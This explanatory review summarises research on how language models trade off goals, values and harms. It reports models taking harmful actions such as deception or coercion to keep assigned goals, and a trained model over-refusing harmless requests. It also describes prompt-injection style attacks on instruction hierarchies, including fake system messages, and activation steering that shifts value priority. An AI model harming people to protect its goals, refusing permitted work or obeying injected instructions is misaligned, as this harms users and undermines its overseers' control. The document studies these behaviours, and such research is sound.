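A veto is more plausible where one option does serious harm. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) assigned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct goals that it could keep only by doing something harmful. The 14 goals range from avoiding a short delay to saving many lives. The 18 harms range from trivial to lethal and fall into six categories, including deception and coercion. Pairing every goal with every harm gives 252 conflicts.

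They first placed goals and harms on separate scales. They asked the language model which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms would be worse to commit, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the answers. This is a logit model that gives each item a position on its scale and uses the gap between two positions to predict which item the language model will choose as worse.

The two scales matched the direction of 99% of the comparisons between goals and 98% of those between harms. None of these questions set a goal against a harm, so the scales could serve as an independent prediction of what the model would do when they conflicted. The prediction was

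log-odds of the harmful choice = a + b × goal importance − c × harm severity.

This formula, which adds goal importance and harm severity, explained 56% of the variation in log-odds on conflicts left out of the fitting. Goal importance alone explained 23%, and harm severity alone explained 30%. If severe harm acted as a general limit, the goal would stop mattering once the harm was bad enough, and a simple sum would predict those conflicts badly. Jaipersaud and Creager also tried a term that lets the effect of the goal depend on severity, and a separate adjustment for each category of harm. Neither raised the explained variation above about 59%. Within this set of conflicts, a sufficiently important goal generally outweighs a severe harm, and no entire category of harm seems to act as a veto.

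In a follow-up where the model acted on its choice, it almost always took the harmful action in 135 of the 252 conflicts and almost never in 62. In some of those 135, most people would probably make the same choice, such as accepting a trivial harm to save lives.

An individual harm could still work as a veto. A formula with a separate effect for every goal and every harm explained 81% of the variation, and letting those effects interact raised this to 89%. So particular harms matter in ways that their place on the severity scale doesn't capture. To test whether a harm is a veto, one could track the log-odds of the model committing it as the goal becomes more important. They should stay flat if the harm is a veto and keep rising if it is only heavily weighted. This test needs access to the model's probabilities, and the data here cover only one model.

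### The same conflict in other settings

Context moved the point at which a goal outweighs a harm. When Jaipersaud and Creager embedded 94 of the conflicts in short fictional scenarios, the log-odds followed roughly

log-odds in the scenario = −7.5 + 1.1 × log-odds in the bare question.

If the model chooses harm 99% of the time when a conflict is posed as a bare question (log-odds of 5), it chooses harm about 12% of the time when the same conflict is posed in the scenario (log-odds of about −2). The ranking of conflicts by how likely the model is to choose harm changes much less, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

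The form of the answer mattered too. The last three rows below come from a simulated mailbox, where the model acts over several turns.

| How the model meets the conflict | Harmful choice or action |
|---|---|
| Scenario, one-letter answer | 38% |
| Scenario, answer in its own words | 48% |
| Scenario, answer as a command to a tool | 74% |
| Mailbox, with the facts and the harmful option spelled out | 45% |
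| Mailbox, with the facts given but the option left to infer | 25% |
| Mailbox, with the facts left to find | 3% |

The 3% rate of harm in the last row may not reflect a veto, because in 84% of those runs the model neither did the harm nor refused to. In the remaining runs, it did the harm about one time in six. A low rate of harm can therefore mean that a model never identified its options. These shares are approximate because a language model sorted the runs, and one of the researchers agreed with it on 25 of the 30 they checked.

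### Abstract questions and concrete conflicts

Models also rank values differently when questions are abstract than when they are concrete. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, compared ten models' answers to both kinds of question. The abstract questions came from a standard psychological questionnaire covering ten basic values, such as security, tradition and benevolence (care for people close to oneself). The concrete questions set two opposed values against each other in a public, professional or personal situation. GPT-4o scored how strongly each answer expressed a value.

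Benevolence and tradition gained priority in the concrete conflicts in all ten models. Conformity and power lost priority in nine, and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) lost it in eight. The design may explain part of this, because the conflicts test each value only against its opposites, so a value's score depends on which opposites it faced.

When Zhang and colleagues invited the models to criticise a value, all ten remained neutral or favourable on balance towards universalism and self-direction (independent thought and action), while most other values drew criticism. They call the values that the models were reluctant to criticise "comparatively protected". This result looks more like evidence of a veto, but a model can decline to criticise a value and still give it up for something else. Self-direction lost priority when the prompt demanded an urgent, binding choice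 between two values, which is hard to reconcile with a veto.

A direct instruction could also overturn the whole ranking. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as someone governed by a single supreme principle, using each of the ten values in turn. The chosen value came first every time, even when it was hedonism, which GPT-5.2 had ranked last.

### Stated and revealed rankings

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the values a model endorses match the ones it acts on. They tested 24 models on 16 values drawn from developers' published principles, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. Each model compared pairs of values in the abstract, which gave its stated ranking, and chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas, which gave its revealed ranking. They calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is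 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

The result depended on whether a model could avoid choosing:

- When it had to pick a side in both parts, the correlation varied widely between models.
- When it could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and the researchers left those answers out, the correlation rose. For Llama 3.1 405B it went from about 0.2 to about 0.7.
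- When it could also give those answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because so few definite choices remained.

The middle result suggests that a model's firmer stated preferences give some information about its choices. The last result suggests that many models have no complete ranking of 16 values, or at least don't express one when they are free not to.

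Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before the dilemmas. This rarely brought the model's choices closer to the ranking and often moved them further away, as it consistently did for Anthropic's Claude models. A single supreme principle is easy to apply to a dilemma, but a ranking of 16 values doesn't specify how serious a breach of one value must be before it outweighs a lower one.

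### Why win rates can't reveal a veto

The revealed ranking uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a win raises a player's rating, and raises it more if the opponent is strong. Here the players are values, and a value wins when the model chooses the action that supports it. The rating depends on how often a value wins and how strong its rivals were, but it doesn't show what opposed the value in each dilemma.

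Privacy can have the same win rate whether a model weighs it against helpfulness or treats it as a veto. Suppose each dilemma sets a breach of privacy of size x against a gain in helpfulness of size y, with both spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1. One model weighs the two and protects privacy when 5x is greater than y. Another vetoes any breach of 0.1 or more and otherwise takes the gain. Both models protect privacy in exactly 90% of dilemmas.

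The two rules disagree in only 5% of dilemmas:

| Breach of privacy | Gain in helpfulness | Weighted sum | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.9 | Takes the gain | Protects privacy |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | Protects privacy | Takes the gain |

Even if a value wins every comparison, it may not be a veto, since a large enough weight would produce the same result. Researchers need to know how much was at stake on each side as well as which value won, so the separate scales for goals and harms are more informative than a ranking of values by how often they win.

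Leaving out neutral answers may make this worse. If a model answers "depends" mostly when two values are closely balanced, leaving those answers out removes the dilemmas that would show how much of one value it would trade for the other.

Forcing an answer can also hide whether someone is torn or indifferent, a problem Flanigan and Si (2026) describe for human judgments in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. Someone who has to choose between saving their mother and saving 1,000 other people may answer arbitrarily because two strong priorities conflict. Someone choosing whether a runaway trolley should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag may also answer arbitrarily, because nothing is at stake. Bradley–Terry and similar models treat both cases as a small difference between two scores. If a language model treated two values as vetoes and a dilemma violated both,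 its forced answers might look like those of a model that gave weight to neither. Flanigan and Si found in simulations that letting people report indecision could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

### Training a strict order of instructions

Developers sometimes want a strict priority and train for it. The best-documented case concerns whose instructions a model follows, although the instructions often protect a value such as privacy. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI ranks four sources, from highest to lowest priority: the system message, which OpenAI writes, the developer of the application, the user, and the output of tools, such as a web page the model has opened.

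They define the intended rule as a filter that runs through the sources in order:

1. Start with every possible response.
2. Keep only the responses that follow the first source's instructions.
3. From those, keep only the ones that follow the next source's instructions. If none does, ignore that source and keep them all.
4. Repeat for the remaining sources.

For a given set of instructions, this is a lexicographic order on pass-or-fail scores. Taken literally, the formula ignores all of a source's instructions if they can't all be met. Under the accompanying explanation, only the instructions that conflict are ignored, which is presumably the intention.

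Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on this rule using high-priority instructions that a short program can check, such as never to output a certain word. During training, a second language model wrote lower-priority messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the instruction, tested each message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revised the message. GPT-5-Mini received a reward when it obeyed the high-priority instruction.

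| Share of tests where the higher-priority instruction prevailed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 sets of tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| System against user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer against user | 83% | 95% |
| System against developer | 86% | 86% |

Training made the priority order more reliable but not strict, and it didn't help when the system message conflicted with the developer. Paid testers who could revise their attacks succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model. Against the trained model, they still succeeded on 11.7%, with an average of 52 attempts per task. Adding a second check on each response lowered their success rate to 7.1%.

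In these failures, the model may have misjudged which source an instruction came from, since some attacks insert a fake system message into the user's text. The failures therefore don't show that the model weighs a user's wishes against the system message. If it did, it would break the rule more often as the user's request became more valuable. Guo and colleagues designed their tasks to be simple and easy to grade, so they didn't vary the value of the request.

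A strict order should also not make the model less helpful when the instructions agree. The model needed specific training for this. Some of the training tasks contain harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, and the model fails if it refuses them. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%. But the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and the helpfulness score on safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. Without these tasks, the model learned something closer to general caution than to a priority between instructions.

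### Priority margins inside the model

A model's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing text, offer evidence beyond its choices about how it handles conflicts between values. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) looked in the activations for a common scale on which values compete. They wrote requests that put two of ten values in conflict. For example, a request for help removing a wasp nest at home sets helpfulness against harmlessness. In most runs, an instruction stated which value should come first. A judge model scored how well the response preserved each value from 0 to 100, and the difference between the two scores is the judged margin.

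In the simplest version of the method, each value i has a fixed number λᵢ, called its loading. The activations for a particular request and response reduce to another number, z, by measuring how far they lie along one direction. The predicted margin between values i and j is

(λᵢ − λⱼ) × z.

Because each loading belongs to one value, Che and Wu could learn loadings from some pairs and predict the outcome for a pair they had left out. They measured accuracy with a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of the responses. Across five models, the average was between 0.69 and 0.81. The predictions were more accurate for conflicts involving helpfulness or autonomy than for conflicts between two protective values, such as fairness and privacy.

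This is some evidence for a shared scale, but the method can't detect a veto or a cycle. For any one set of activations, the margin between harmlessness and privacy plus the margin between privacy and helpfulness always equals the margin between harmlessness and helpfulness. The formula therefore assumes a single ordering of the values for each response. The analysis also excludes responses with a judged margin below 15 points in either direction, so the data contain few close cases. For conflicts between protective values in the Qwen models, this excluded more than half of the responses.

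Che and Wu then changed the activations in one of the five models, Qwen2.5-7B. At one layer, they held the activations at a fixed position along a direction learned from other pairs of values. Moving this position from one side to the other shifted the judged margin by an average of 42.8 points, on a scale from −100 to 100. Random directions shifted it by 3.2 points, and directions learned from the same pair of values shifted it by 59.0.

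In a separate test with directions learned from the same pair, the average margin changed gradually as the intervention grew stronger. A weighted trade-off would produce that pattern, but so would a sharp cutoff at a different point for each request. The strongest interventions also made the responses less coherent.

Che and Wu caution that these results don't identify the process the model normally uses to settle such conflicts. Identifying it would take causal tests that separate a change in priorities from a change in writing quality, with settings chosen on a separate set of requests. Their test of gradual change used requests that overlapped with those used to choose the settings. Pushing activations in some direction can also change which value takes priority, even if the model doesn't rely on that direction without the intervention.
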